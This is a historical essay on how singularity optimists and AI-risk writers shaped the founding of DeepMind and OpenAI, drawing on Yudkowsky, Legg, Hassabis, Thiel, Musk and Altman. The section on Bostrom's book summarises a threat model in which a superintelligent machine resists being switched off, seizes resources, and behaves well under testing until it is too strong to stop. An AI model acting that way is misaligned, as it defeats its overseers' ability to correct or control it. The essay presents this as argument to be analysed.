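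This is one side of a quarrel between two people who wanted the same audience, but it is good evidence of what Yudkowsky wanted in June 2002. He complained that Kurzweil wasn't getting anyone to work on the Singularity, not that he was luring people into dangerous work. He saw no reason to congratulate Kurzweil on his altruism until Kurzweil called on college students to enter "Singularity-related professions" or gave some money to brain-modelling research.

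Yudkowsky nevertheless thought Kurzweil probably did more good than harm, because people who liked Kurzweil's version might search for "Singularity" and find the institute. He described Kurzweil as "a man with an idea" and himself and his readers as "people with a cause".

On this account, Kurzweil makes superhuman AI seem plausible and attractive, and Yudkowsky then gives interested readers something to do about it. Both would have recruited anyone who took that route. Yudkowsky had no figures on how many people did, and he may have underestimated how much Kurzweil's forecasts, with their specific dates, could motivate a founder on their own.

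### What changed in 2002

The full reversal probably came a few months after this exchange. Yudkowsky dates it to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), but in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), written the same month, he says he is unsure of the order of events and even of the year. A commenter on the second essay thought that most of the events had happened about a year earlier. The June 2002 message counts against the earlier date, since Yudkowsky was then still criticising Kurzweil for failing to accelerate the singularity. MIRI dates its own shift to around 2003, which fits a change in the second half of 2002.

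Yudkowsky changed his mind because he came to a new view of what intelligence is. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which also produces intricate designs but cannot look ahead. Then, for a science fiction story, he invented a physical effect that guaranteed a particular outcome by arranging the events before it. He noticed that all three limit the future to a narrow range of outcomes, and he called anything that does this an "optimization process".

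On this view, a mind needs a model that links actions to their outcomes, and a utility function that scores the outcomes. Improving the model makes the mind better at getting what it wants without improving its goals. A machine could therefore be extremely intelligent and still steer the world towards something pointless. Before adopting this view, Yudkowsky had not been sure that a superintelligence could fill the universe with paperclips.

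He then re-examined an AI design he had made in 1997. As far as he could tell, it would have wiped out humanity and converted everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. In 1998 he had been willing to see humanity die for the sake of something greater, but he now saw that its death might produce only idle computers.

Goertzel still rejects this argument, at least as a guide to practice. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he grants that any level of intelligence could in theory be paired with any set of values, but he thinks certain kinds of minds naturally develop certain kinds of values. He argues that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and also tend to be more compassionate, and that developers can already influence how language models behave by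 training them. His view is a milder version of the belief that Yudkowsky gave up. The mammal example gives it only limited support, because mammals care for their young and often live in groups, and this could explain their compassion instead of their intelligence.

### Warnings from a would-be builder

Yudkowsky still planned to build AGI, but he gave up the plan to start at once. He decided he had to say "I'm not ready to write code", which he found hard because it lowered his status among AGI researchers, who respected people with programs or at least people who needed only funding to begin.

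In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality. Timelines presumes that this book became the Sequences, the series of essays that he finished in 2009 and that LessWrong grew out of. If so, the founding text of the community most closely associated with AI risk began as a way to recruit programmers to build a superhuman AI.

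In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to specify what such an AI should aim at, which is only necessary if someone is going to build it. Roughly, he proposed that it should do what humanity would want if we knew more and thought more clearly.

The institute's official purpose, as stated in its tax filings, changed slowly. From 2000 to 2006 it was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence." In 2007 it became to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and to support research. The institute added a reference to humanity surviving future technologies in 2010, but it didn't say it would build AGI "as necessary" until 2013. It also funded AGI work during this period. Goertzel became its director of research in 2007, and in 2008 a grant from the institute helped him start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project.

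Sorting Yudkowsky's writing by date is therefore better than sorting it by author, but it still doesn't fully separate the two messages, because after 2002 he usually delivered them together. The combination could recruit an ambitious reader more effectively than optimism alone, because it offered a duty as well as a prize. The reader also has to believe that they are one of the few people fit to build the machine, which founders usually find easy to believe.

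Some readers agreed with Yudkowsky that the problem was serious but disagreed about what to do. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, wrote in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that Yudkowsky's strategy was risky. Legg expected that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving safety beforehand was unlikely to build AGI first. He also thought people who worked on safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things.

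Goertzel thinks Yudkowsky has contradicted himself for decades, swinging between saying that only he could build safe AGI and saying that anyone who builds it will kill everyone. Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited his company, Webmind, in 2000 to persuade the staff to stop their work or at least think hard about safety. During the visit, Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, a programming language he was designing for AGI.

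If Goertzel's account is right, Yudkowsky was urging others to slow down in the same year he founded an institute to go as fast as possible. But Goertzel is recalling events from about 25 years earlier, and some of his other dates are wrong. He places his time at the institute in the early 2000s, although his time there began in 2007, and he dates his book *Artificial General Intelligence* to 2005, two years before it came out. Yudkowsky may well have raised safety with Webmind, since he began to worry about it that year, but he is less likely to have gone there mainly to stop the work.

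The charge of contradiction is also a little unfair to Yudkowsky's later views. Someone can consistently believe that nobody should build AGI until they know how to make it safe, and that their own group is the most likely to find out how. Yudkowsky has since become more pessimistic about finding out, and now doubts that people can solve the problem without first enhancing their own intelligence.

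### Thiel and the Singularity Summit

Peter Thiel became involved with the institute when it was offering both messages. It had moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005 under a new executive director, Tyler Emerson. Thiel and Yudkowsky became friends over dinners that began that year, and in December Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations. By February 2006, other donors had given the full amount and Thiel had joined the institute's board of advisers, according to Timelines. He and his foundation remained important funders until 2015.

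When Thiel made this offer, the institute's official purpose was still to create a self-improving AI. He was therefore supporting a project to build superhuman AI whose chief theorist believed that most other such projects would end in disaster. His gift is equally consistent with hope for AI's benefits and fear of its dangers, so it is not good evidence of which moved him more. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* notes that Yudkowsky later helped introduce DeepMind's founders to Thiel.

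Yudkowsky, Thiel and Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, which was first held at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The speakers included Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who had argued that people should give up some of these technologies. The audience heard that superhuman AI was on schedule, that it might kill everyone, and that perhaps we should not want it.

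The Summit probably did more for the optimists' message than for the institute's. In December 2012, the institute sold it to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. Joshua Fox, who welcomed the sale, said the Summit had always been "off-topic" for the institute and closer in spirit to its new owner. That is only one person's view, but the institute's decision to sell the Summit and concentrate on research suggests that its leaders did not see it as their main way of spreading the warning.

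Yudkowsky tried, with limited success, to keep his message distinct from Kurzweil's. He told readers of his website that the singularity he worked on had "little to do with Moore's Law" and that they should forget the word. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed him in 2008 and took him for a disciple of Kurzweil, as he admits in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Horgan made this mistake six years after Yudkowsky had publicly rejected Kurzweil's version, so an investor who heard both men at the same conference might not reliably remember which one had been persuasive.

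## DeepMind: what drew Legg, Hassabis and their first investor

Shane Legg calls DeepMind the first AGI company. He founded it in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Peter Thiel was their first investor. Both the optimists and the risk writers can claim some credit for it. Legg has traced his beliefs to Kurzweil, but a biographer of Sam Altman traces them to Yudkowsky. Thiel had dealt with both Kurzweil and Yudkowsky for years. Hassabis's desire to build AGI seems to owe little to either of them.

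### Two accounts of how Legg began

Legg told TIME in 2023 that more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer who had read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he had predicted human-level AI by 2028. He took the prediction seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he began a PhD at an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. The journalist Keach Hagey reports instead, in a 2025 biography of Altman, that a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000 made Legg take superintelligence seriously.

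Both accounts can be true, because they explain different beliefs. Legg described what he took from Kurzweil in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted the book's claims that computers would keep getting exponentially faster for decades and that the world's stock of data would expand in the same way. He then reasoned as follows:

1. The more computing power and data there are, the more valuable it is to have an algorithm that can make use of them.
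2. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to look for such algorithms, and will probably find some.
3. Better algorithms make computing power and data more valuable in turn, which attracts more investment.
4. During the 2020s, it should become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and this would eventually unlock AGI.

This argument gives reasons to think AGI is feasible and a rough date to expect it, but it doesn't address whether AGI would be good or bad. It also differs from Kurzweil's usual argument, which relied on engineers copying the brain.

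It is harder to say which influence came first. Legg told Patel that he formed these beliefs "around 2001", which would put the talk first. But in a blog post at the end of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that his prediction "for the last 10 years" had been roughly human-level AGI in 2025. Taken literally, this dates the prediction to about the end of 1999, before the talk. He may have rounded to ten years, especially in a post about the end of a decade, but he also gave the 2001 date from memory, more than twenty years later. The talk probably came first, though only by a year or so, and I wouldn't rely much on the order.

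The blog post also corrects TIME's account of the prediction. Legg originally said 2025. In 2009, he tried to quantify his uncertainty. His most likely year was still about 2025, but the chance that AGI would arrive in the 2030s raised the average to 2028. He gave a 90% probability to the years from 2018 to 2036. His estimate has hardly changed since. The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that he now applies the 2028 date to an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

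Neither Kurzweil nor Yudkowsky introduced Legg to the subject. In 1990, as a teenager, he evidently disagreed with people who told him that supercomputers could not keep getting exponentially faster for another decade. In 1996, three years before Kurzweil's book came out, he wrote a master's thesis on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of ideal prediction. The method combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. No computer can carry it out exactly, but it precisely defines perfect learning from data.

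Legg also heard Yudkowsky's talk at his workplace, Ben Goertzel's start-up Webmind, which was already trying to build a general AI. Yudkowsky therefore can't have drawn Legg into AGI work.

The evidence for Kurzweil's influence is stronger for Legg's next step, his return to university, since Legg himself connects it with the forecast. But Legg also needed something else to do, because Webmind ran out of money in 2001.

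### What the talk offered

When Yudkowsky went to Webmind in 2000, he was probably an enthusiast, since he founded his institute that year to build superhuman AI. His first serious doubt came only after he had found a funder for the institute, so he would have had that doubt if he spoke in the autumn, but not if he spoke early in the year.

Goertzel remembers both caution and plans for building AGI from the visit, which suggests that the Webmind staff heard about both promise and danger from a speaker who wanted superintelligence to arrive soon.

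Even if Hagey's account is entirely right, it does not show that a warning recruited Legg. He came away from the talk taking superintelligence seriously, but a hopeful speaker could also have convinced him by showing how high the stakes were. The optimists also deserve part of the credit for the talk, because Yudkowsky took up the cause after reading Vinge.

Yudkowsky was not yet a doomer in 2000, which matters for Torres's argument because it treats his influence on DeepMind as a doomer's influence. If cautionary writing influenced Legg, it must have done so between Yudkowsky's change of mind and the founding of DeepMind. We can check this because Legg wrote a good deal during those years.

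### What Legg wrote before DeepMind

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is a mostly mathematical study of agents that learn to act optimally in initially unknown environments. His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had designed an ideal agent of this kind, called AIXI, by combining Solomonoff induction with a reward signal and a search over possible actions. AIXI is impossible to build, but it sets an upper limit on what any real agent could achieve.

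Legg and Hutter also proposed a measure of intelligence. Roughly, an agent's score is the sum, over all computable environments, of its expected reward in each one multiplied by a weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments count for more because their programs are shorter. Legg told Patel that the measure has two weaknesses: nobody can compute it, and the weights depend on which computer is arbitrarily chosen to run the programs.

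This work explains much of Legg's confidence that superintelligence was possible, and it draws little on either the singularity optimists or the AI-risk writers. His scale includes humans among many possible agents and gives no reason to expect them near the top, so a researcher who thinks in these terms doesn't need to accept anyone's forecast to believe that a machine could surpass us.

Hagey reports that the thesis also described such a machine as an existential threat. It ends by suggesting that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. The Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence awarded Legg a $10,000 prize for his work. By 2008, then, he was in touch with the movement and shared its beliefs that AGI could be disastrous and that it could bring great prosperity.

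The clearest evidence of how he combined them comes from a talk he gave in London on Halloween 2009 to about 50 people at a transhumanist meeting. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, describes the last of its 43 slides. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s:

1. Desktop computers would be able to do a thousand trillion calculations a second.
2. Researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks, an early kind of deep learning.
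3. Neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

He concluded that many groups would by then be working on brain-like AGI, and that some would get promising results and gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. He also concluded that there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for AI that reliably benefits people.

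Legg's argument draws on both singularity optimists and AI-risk writers. It starts with the kind of hardware trend that Moravec and Kurzweil used, which gives it urgency, and ends with Yudkowsky's safety problem, which makes the prospect of AGI frightening.

Legg was not simply repeating Kurzweil, however. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, written two months after the forecast, he plotted 50 years of supercomputer speeds himself. He had long been sceptical of Kurzweil's claim that the rate of exponential growth was itself increasing, and though he now saw some evidence for it, he doubted that the increase would last. He thought computing power was probably no longer the main obstacle. The remaining problem was to find the right algorithms, which he expected to come from neuroscience and machine learning.

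Legg's replies to comments on the post show that his worry was sincere. When Carl Shulman pointed out that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, strongly disagreed with such an early date, Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," which suggests that he wanted AGI to take longer than he had predicted. Within a year, he had co-founded DeepMind to build it.

Another blog post from 2009 helps to explain why. Legg wrote that Yudkowsky's institute seemed to regard AGI as so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could make it safe. He thought this amounted to betting on a single, heavily handicapped horse. He preferred something like a venture capital firm for AGI, which would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious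 progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

This is the best evidence that cautionary writing affected the founding of DeepMind. Legg agreed with the institute about the problem, rejected its solution, and proposed an organisation that would pursue AGI more quickly. He had already told Yudkowsky in 2008 that a group that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to reach AGI first. If he was right, someone who cares about safety has a reason to join the race, even if the writer who warned them of the danger wanted them to slow down.

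Legg had been working on machine intelligence, on and off, for more than a decade, and he would very probably have continued without any warnings about AI risk. His fear may have affected what kind of organisation he wanted much more than whether he wanted to build AGI.

DeepMind's early years are also only moderate evidence that safety was the motive. When Patel suggested to Legg that he had started DeepMind to accelerate safety, Legg replied that he had worried about the subject "well before DeepMind", but he didn't say that it was why he founded the company. He also said that DeepMind had always had an AGI safety group, yet he dated its first safety hire to about 2013, and that person agreed to work on it only part-time because he feared harming his career. The difficulty of hiring is a reasonable explanation for the delay. Still, for roughly its first three years, DeepMind had researchers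 building AI but had hired nobody to work on making AGI safe.

Torres quotes Legg ranking AI as his top risk of the century, but that remark comes from a LessWrong interview in June 2011, too late to explain the founding of DeepMind. However, the thesis and the Halloween talk show that he held much the same view before the company was founded.

In the interview, Legg said the chance of human extinction from badly made AI might be 5% or 50% within about a year of human-level AI, and that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. He thought it was hard to make AGI safe before knowing how it would work. He also thought awareness of the risk was too low, but that raising it could be "a double edged sword". By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, he thought, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. Like the risk writers whom Landau-Taylor questioned two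 years later, Legg could see how warnings might speed up AI development.

### Hassabis took another route

Sebastian Mallaby, who published the Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine* in 2026, says Hassabis was never part of the singularity crowd. Hassabis's career supports this. Before he met Legg in 2009, he had spent most of his life on chess, computer games and the brain.

Hassabis reached a chess rating of 2300, about master strength, at age 13. He has often said that chess made him think about thinking, since a player who wants to improve has to ask how the mind comes up with its moves and why it sometimes fails. As a teenager he worked on *Theme Park*, a game in which simulated visitors react to how well the player runs an amusement park. He later studied computer science at Cambridge, worked on the AI in other games, and ran his own games studio until it closed in 2005.

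He then took a PhD in neuroscience at University College London, finishing in 2009, where he studied episodic memory, the memory of particular events. He and his colleagues found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for such memories, also had trouble imagining new scenes. This suggested that remembering and imagining rely on some of the same mechanisms, the kind of hint an AI designer might hope to get from the brain.

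Hassabis presents these steps as preparation for building AGI. This is probably partly hindsight, since people tend to make their careers sound more planned than they were, and the failure of a games studio is reason enough to try something new. But every step involved AI. *Theme Park* came out in 1994, two years before Yudkowsky announced his first essay on the singularity, so Yudkowsky wasn't the source of Hassabis's interest in intelligent machines.

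The older optimists could have been an influence, because Moravec's *Mind Children* had appeared in 1988. But the optimistic vision that Hassabis mentions comes from fiction. He admires Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent superintelligent machines look after a society where nobody lacks anything. Banks made the value of superintelligence vivid, but he did not give a date or tell readers that they could build it. Many people enjoyed the novels without trying to build such machines, but Hassabis could imagine doing it himself because he could program, had run a company and had studied the brain.

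Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026) describes Hassabis as believing that AGI was achievable and that people should build it "safely and deliberately". He may have picked up the belief in safety through Legg, who was giving talks about the singularity at University College London the year they met, rather than directly from Yudkowsky's essays. Kurzweil's forecasts may have reached him the same way. If so, both kinds of writing influenced him indirectly, when he already wanted to work on AI.

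Hassabis may also have influenced Legg. At the end of 2009, Legg wrote that he had learned far more neuroscience that year than ever before, and that the brain looked like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". He was working in a neuroscience unit at the time, so he could have learned this from other people too. Either way, their shared plan to use the brain as a guide came more from neuroscience research than from anything Kurzweil or Yudkowsky had written.

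Suleyman, the third founder, was a progressive activist. TIME describes him as a childhood friend of Hassabis, and he presumably came to the company through that friendship.

### The 2010 Summit and Thiel's money

Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. Hassabis talked about how neuroscience could help build AGI. They needed money and hoped to get it from Thiel, who helped fund the Summit. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel.

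By Hassabis's account, he had planned how to get Thiel's attention. He knew that plenty of people would be pitching companies and Thiel had been a strong chess player when young. So when they met at a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis talked about chess. He suggested that the game had lasted because the bishop and the knight are worth about the same but move differently, which creates tension. Thiel was interested and invited the founders back the next day to pitch their company.

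Thiel decided to invest. Some reports put the amount at $2.25 million and others at $1.85 million. Part of the gap could come from converting pounds into dollars, since DeepMind was a British company, or from counting different payments or Thiel entities. I don't know which figure is right, so "about two million dollars" is safer. On either figure, Thiel put roughly as much into DeepMind as he gave to Yudkowsky's institute over the years.

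Legg and Hassabis arrived at the Summit with a plan for a company, which they incorporated that autumn, so Yudkowsky did not need to persuade them. He introduced them to an investor, which would have helped them whether or not they agreed with his writing. Legg in fact disagreed with him about strategy. The introduction is therefore evidence that Yudkowsky's contacts influenced DeepMind's founding, not that his warnings did.

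Yudkowsky's ideas might still have made Thiel more open to funding DeepMind. In 2010 most investors would have found a plan to build AGI bizarre. Legg wrote at the time that most of the AGI researchers he knew avoided the term in their papers because they feared other academics would think them cranks. But Thiel had spent about five years around people who took superhuman AI seriously, including Yudkowsky but also Kurzweil, with whom Thiel and Yudkowsky had started the Summit. Thiel might have invested because he wanted the benefits of AGI, because he feared its dangers, or because he was impressed by Hassabis and liked unusual companies. We can't tell which from the investment alone.

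The introduction seems stranger given the institute's reputation. Two months after the Summit, Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, responded to people who had attacked his AGI project under the institute's influence. Its followers now associated it with the view that building AGI without a proof of safety was likely to be disastrous, yet its chief theorist had just helped two AGI builders find an investor. Goertzel also noted that he and Kurzweil were both advisers to the institute, so an outsider might understandably not have seen two separate camps.

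Altman was therefore right that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get money. Torres's more careful claim, that DeepMind might not have started when it did, is also plausible. The founders might well have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky's introduction, since they were speaking at a conference Thiel supported and had planned how to approach him. But if the institute and its Summit had never existed, they would have had to find another way to reach Thiel, and he might have been less receptive.

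Legg told Patel that DeepMind had probably accelerated AI, but that much of the progress would have happened before long anyway, because several researchers often arrive at the same idea at about the same time. He is hardly a neutral judge of whether his company sped up a technology he considers dangerous, though he admits that it probably did. His argument applies better to research than to funding, since several laboratories may have been close to the same algorithm in 2010 but very few investors were ready to fund an AGI company.

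## OpenAI: Musk, Altman and the book Superintelligence

Elon Musk and Sam Altman both publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how superhuman AI might kill everyone, before they co-founded OpenAI to build AGI. The book came out in Britain in July 2014. Musk praised it that August and Altman the following February, and they announced OpenAI in December 2015.

Although we would expect this order of events if a warning had drawn them to AGI, both were interested in it before the book came out. Musk had already tried to buy an AGI company, and Altman had already written that AGI might be the most important technology ever.

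### The warning and the prize in Bostrom's book

Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help them build nests and watch for cats. Most of the flock flies off to look for an owl egg, and only a few stay behind to work out how to tame an owl. According to The Independent's *What is superintelligence?*, he leaves the story unfinished because he thinks humanity is still looking for the egg.

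His main argument, somewhat simplified, goes like this:

1. A machine that reaches human-level intelligence might soon go far beyond it.
2. The first project to build a superintelligence might then gain such a lead that it could shape the whole future.
3. A machine can combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a superintelligence would care about us.
4. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off.
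5. Unless people solve the problem of controlling such a machine before they build it, the likely result is human extinction.

Bostrom adds that testing might not reveal the danger, because a machine with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until it was too strong to stop.

Bostrom drew heavily on Yudkowsky's work, so most of this was familiar to people who had read Yudkowsky. But Bostrom published it as an academic book with a leading university press, which made it much easier for a busy investor to take seriously than several hundred blog posts.

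Bostrom also estimated that the resources of the reachable universe could support at least 10^58 human lives, if computers ran those lives as simulations. I. J. Good's earlier estimate, that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much as one economist, looks modest by comparison. Bostrom wanted to show how much we could lose through a mistake, but the number also measures how much we could gain by getting it right. A reader who accepts it, and who trusts their own judgement more than other people's, has at least as strong a reason to build the machine as any reader of Kurzweil.

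Bostrom was more careful about dates. He thought human-level AI had a fairly good chance of arriving by mid-century, but might come much sooner or much later. So he argued for two parts of the prize message, feasibility and value, but hedged on the third, timing.

Bostrom wanted work on control to get ahead of work on capability, and he warned that teams racing each other would cut corners on safety. He favoured collaboration, and he proposed as a principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. He did not tell his readers to start companies, but an ambitious reader could easily conclude from step 2 that if the first project might decide everything, it matters enormously who runs it.

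### Musk was worried already

At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that he had had "extreme concerns about AI for a very long time", according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*. *Elon musk sam altman trial day one* (2026) reports that he had worried about AI since childhood. A litigant's memory of his childhood is weak evidence, but there are better reasons to think that his concern predated *Superintelligence*.

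Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes a 2012 lunch between Musk and Demis Hassabis at SpaceX. Musk said he wanted to settle Mars so that humanity could survive a catastrophe on Earth. Hassabis suggested adding AI to the list of catastrophes, since superintelligent machines might decide to get rid of us. According to Isaacson, Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind, and he told CNBC in June 2014 that he had done it to keep an eye on AI, not to make money.

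Hassabis, who had alarmed Musk, was therefore building AGI himself. If he got the idea from Shane Legg, cautionary writing did reach Musk before Bostrom's book, but only through two people who had founded an AGI company despite its warnings.

*Book review*, an online review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, quotes Mallaby's account of how Musk tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity". Hassabis sold to Google instead, mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power. Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter a year later.

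The failed bid is the best evidence of what Musk would have done without *Superintelligence*. He was willing to own an AGI company about six months before Bostrom's book appeared, and gave safety as his reason, so he can't have got that idea from the book.

The book probably strengthened Musk's worry and gave him a respectable authority to cite. In August 2014 he recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like summoning a demon. He also gave $10 million to study the danger, according to *Superintelligence FAQ*, which is loosely adapted from Bostrom's book. The FAQ also quotes Bill Gates as saying that he was concerned about superintelligence and did not understand why some people weren't.

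That gift, which Musk announced in January 2015, complicates the claim that warnings about AI led him to build it. Soon after reading *Superintelligence*, he paid for safety research, as Bostrom would have wanted. Gates read the same arguments and did not found an AGI company. Something besides the warnings must help explain why Musk was funding an AI laboratory by the end of the year.

### Two years of Altman's blog

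Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, left a clearer record of how his views changed. In *AI*, a short blog post that his biographer Keach Hagey dates to February 2014, he named artificial intelligence as the trend a friend was probably wrong to ignore. A year later he wrote two much longer posts, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* dates to February 2015. The first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, explains why people should be afraid. The second, which appears with it on the blog page *Technology predictions*, proposes what governments should do.

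| | February 2014 | February 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible? | AGI "might work" | Very likely at some point |
| Near? | Hard to say how close | Probably decades away, but hard to be confident |
| Vastly valuable? | Potentially the biggest development in technology ever | Could solve many serious problems, but this is "not the default case" |
| Vastly dangerous? | No mention of extinction | Probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence |
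| What to do | Pay attention | Regulate it and fund safety research |

Altman already held the value claim in 2014, in nearly its strongest form. He was less sure about feasibility, but in both 2014 and 2015 he took hope from an idea of the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Ng believed that the brain might learn everything with a single algorithm, since the part that processes sound can also learn to process sight. If so, researchers might need only one big discovery. In 2015 Altman wrote that we might be "one algorithm away", and recalled that his undergraduate adviser had been excited about AI again for the same reason. He mentioned neither Kurzweil nor Bostrom in this part of his argument. He had also been a student in Stanford's AI laboratory long before *Superintelligence* came out.

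The new element in 2015 was the danger, and Bostrom's influence there is easy to see. Altman called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic. He argued that a machine would not need to hate us to wipe us out, because most goals could use resources that people are using. This is Bostrom's step 4, but Altman gave a more everyday example, that we wash our hands without any ill will towards bacteria.

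AI had also advanced in the meantime. In a footnote, Altman wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, had both done better than he expected. He cited programs that could describe complex photographs and programs that could beat people at video games the programs had never seen before. DeepMind had become famous for its game-playing programs. So part of Altman's new urgency came from watching an AGI company succeed, and he might have felt some of it without Bostrom's writing.

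Altman also thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic; Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism; and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute. So Yudkowsky could have influenced Altman through Muehlhauser as well as through Bostrom's book. This makes Altman's later tribute to Yudkowsky more believable, although a writer has usually made up his mind before anyone comments on a draft.

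In the second post, Altman wanted governments to monitor groups working on superhuman AI and to require safeguards, such as developing the more advanced systems only on computers cut off from the internet. He doubted that this would prevent much beyond accidental errors. He also wrote that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and that what happened with the first superhuman machine would be very important. Together, these two beliefs would give anyone who considered himself one of the good guys a reason to start a laboratory.

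### Someone other than Google

Altman got there in about three months. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk a proposal, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces along with much of the founders' later correspondence. His reasoning was brief:

1. It is almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI.
2. If it is going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".
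3. Y Combinator could therefore start a "Manhattan Project for AI", hire many of the fifty or so best researchers, and have a nonprofit hold the technology for the world.

Musk answered that it was probably worth a conversation. In June, Altman proposed that the laboratory try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all."

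The first step is Vernor Vinge's old claim that restraint is futile, and Altman supported it no better than Vinge had. The second step has a larger gap, because a rival project gives the world an alternative to Google but also gives Google a reason to hurry. Bostrom had warned about this kind of race, and Altman did not mention it in his email.

Musk gave a simpler account in court, testifying that "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Page, the co-founder of Google, had been a close friend. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine as long as the AI survived. When Musk called this insane, Page accused him of favouring his own species.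 Musk said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on an open-source nonprofit.

This account of a private argument comes from Musk alone, and it suited his case in court. If it is accurate, Page held a view close to Hans Moravec's, that machines which replace us would be our worthy successors. Musk would then have founded a rival to DeepMind partly because Page, whose company owned it, held the optimists' most extreme opinion.

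The dates do not fit Musk's claim very well. Musk placed the conversation in 2015. Isaacson describes Musk and Page quarrelling at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while The New York Times places a similar scene at his party in July 2015. They may have argued more than once. The July quarrel came after Altman had proposed the laboratory and Musk had agreed to the plan, and if the 2013 quarrel was the decisive one, Musk waited two years to act on it. Either way, Page may have convinced Musk that Google couldn't be trusted, but Altman proposed the project.

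Musk's other reasons concerned Google's position more than Page's philosophy. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, with no counterbalance. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also said he had explained his fears to President Obama in 2015. He said he turned to building a competitor after neither the government nor Google responded as he had hoped.

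The emails from that autumn show the same mixture of fear and rivalry. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a November 2015 message in which Musk suggested calling the laboratory "Freemind", to convey the opposite of what he saw as DeepMind's wish for one ring to rule them all. In the same exchange he accepted that he would have less time for SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed that AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, he wrote, then "action should follow belief". This is probably as direct a statement as we will find of a founder acting out of fear.

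According to the passages from Mallaby in *Book review*, Hassabis had hoped to gather the best scientists in a single project, which he thought gave the best chance of safe AI. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX. They then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt double-crossed. Both sides thought it mattered enormously who built AGI first, but they drew opposite conclusions from this.

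### What Bostrom's readers left out

A week after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that its founders had missed Bostrom's point. He complained that they kept discussing who would "use" a superintelligence, as if it were a microwave. The founders feared that a villain might get hold of it. Alexander replied that we should be relieved if even a villain could control the first superintelligence, because it was much more likely that nobody could.

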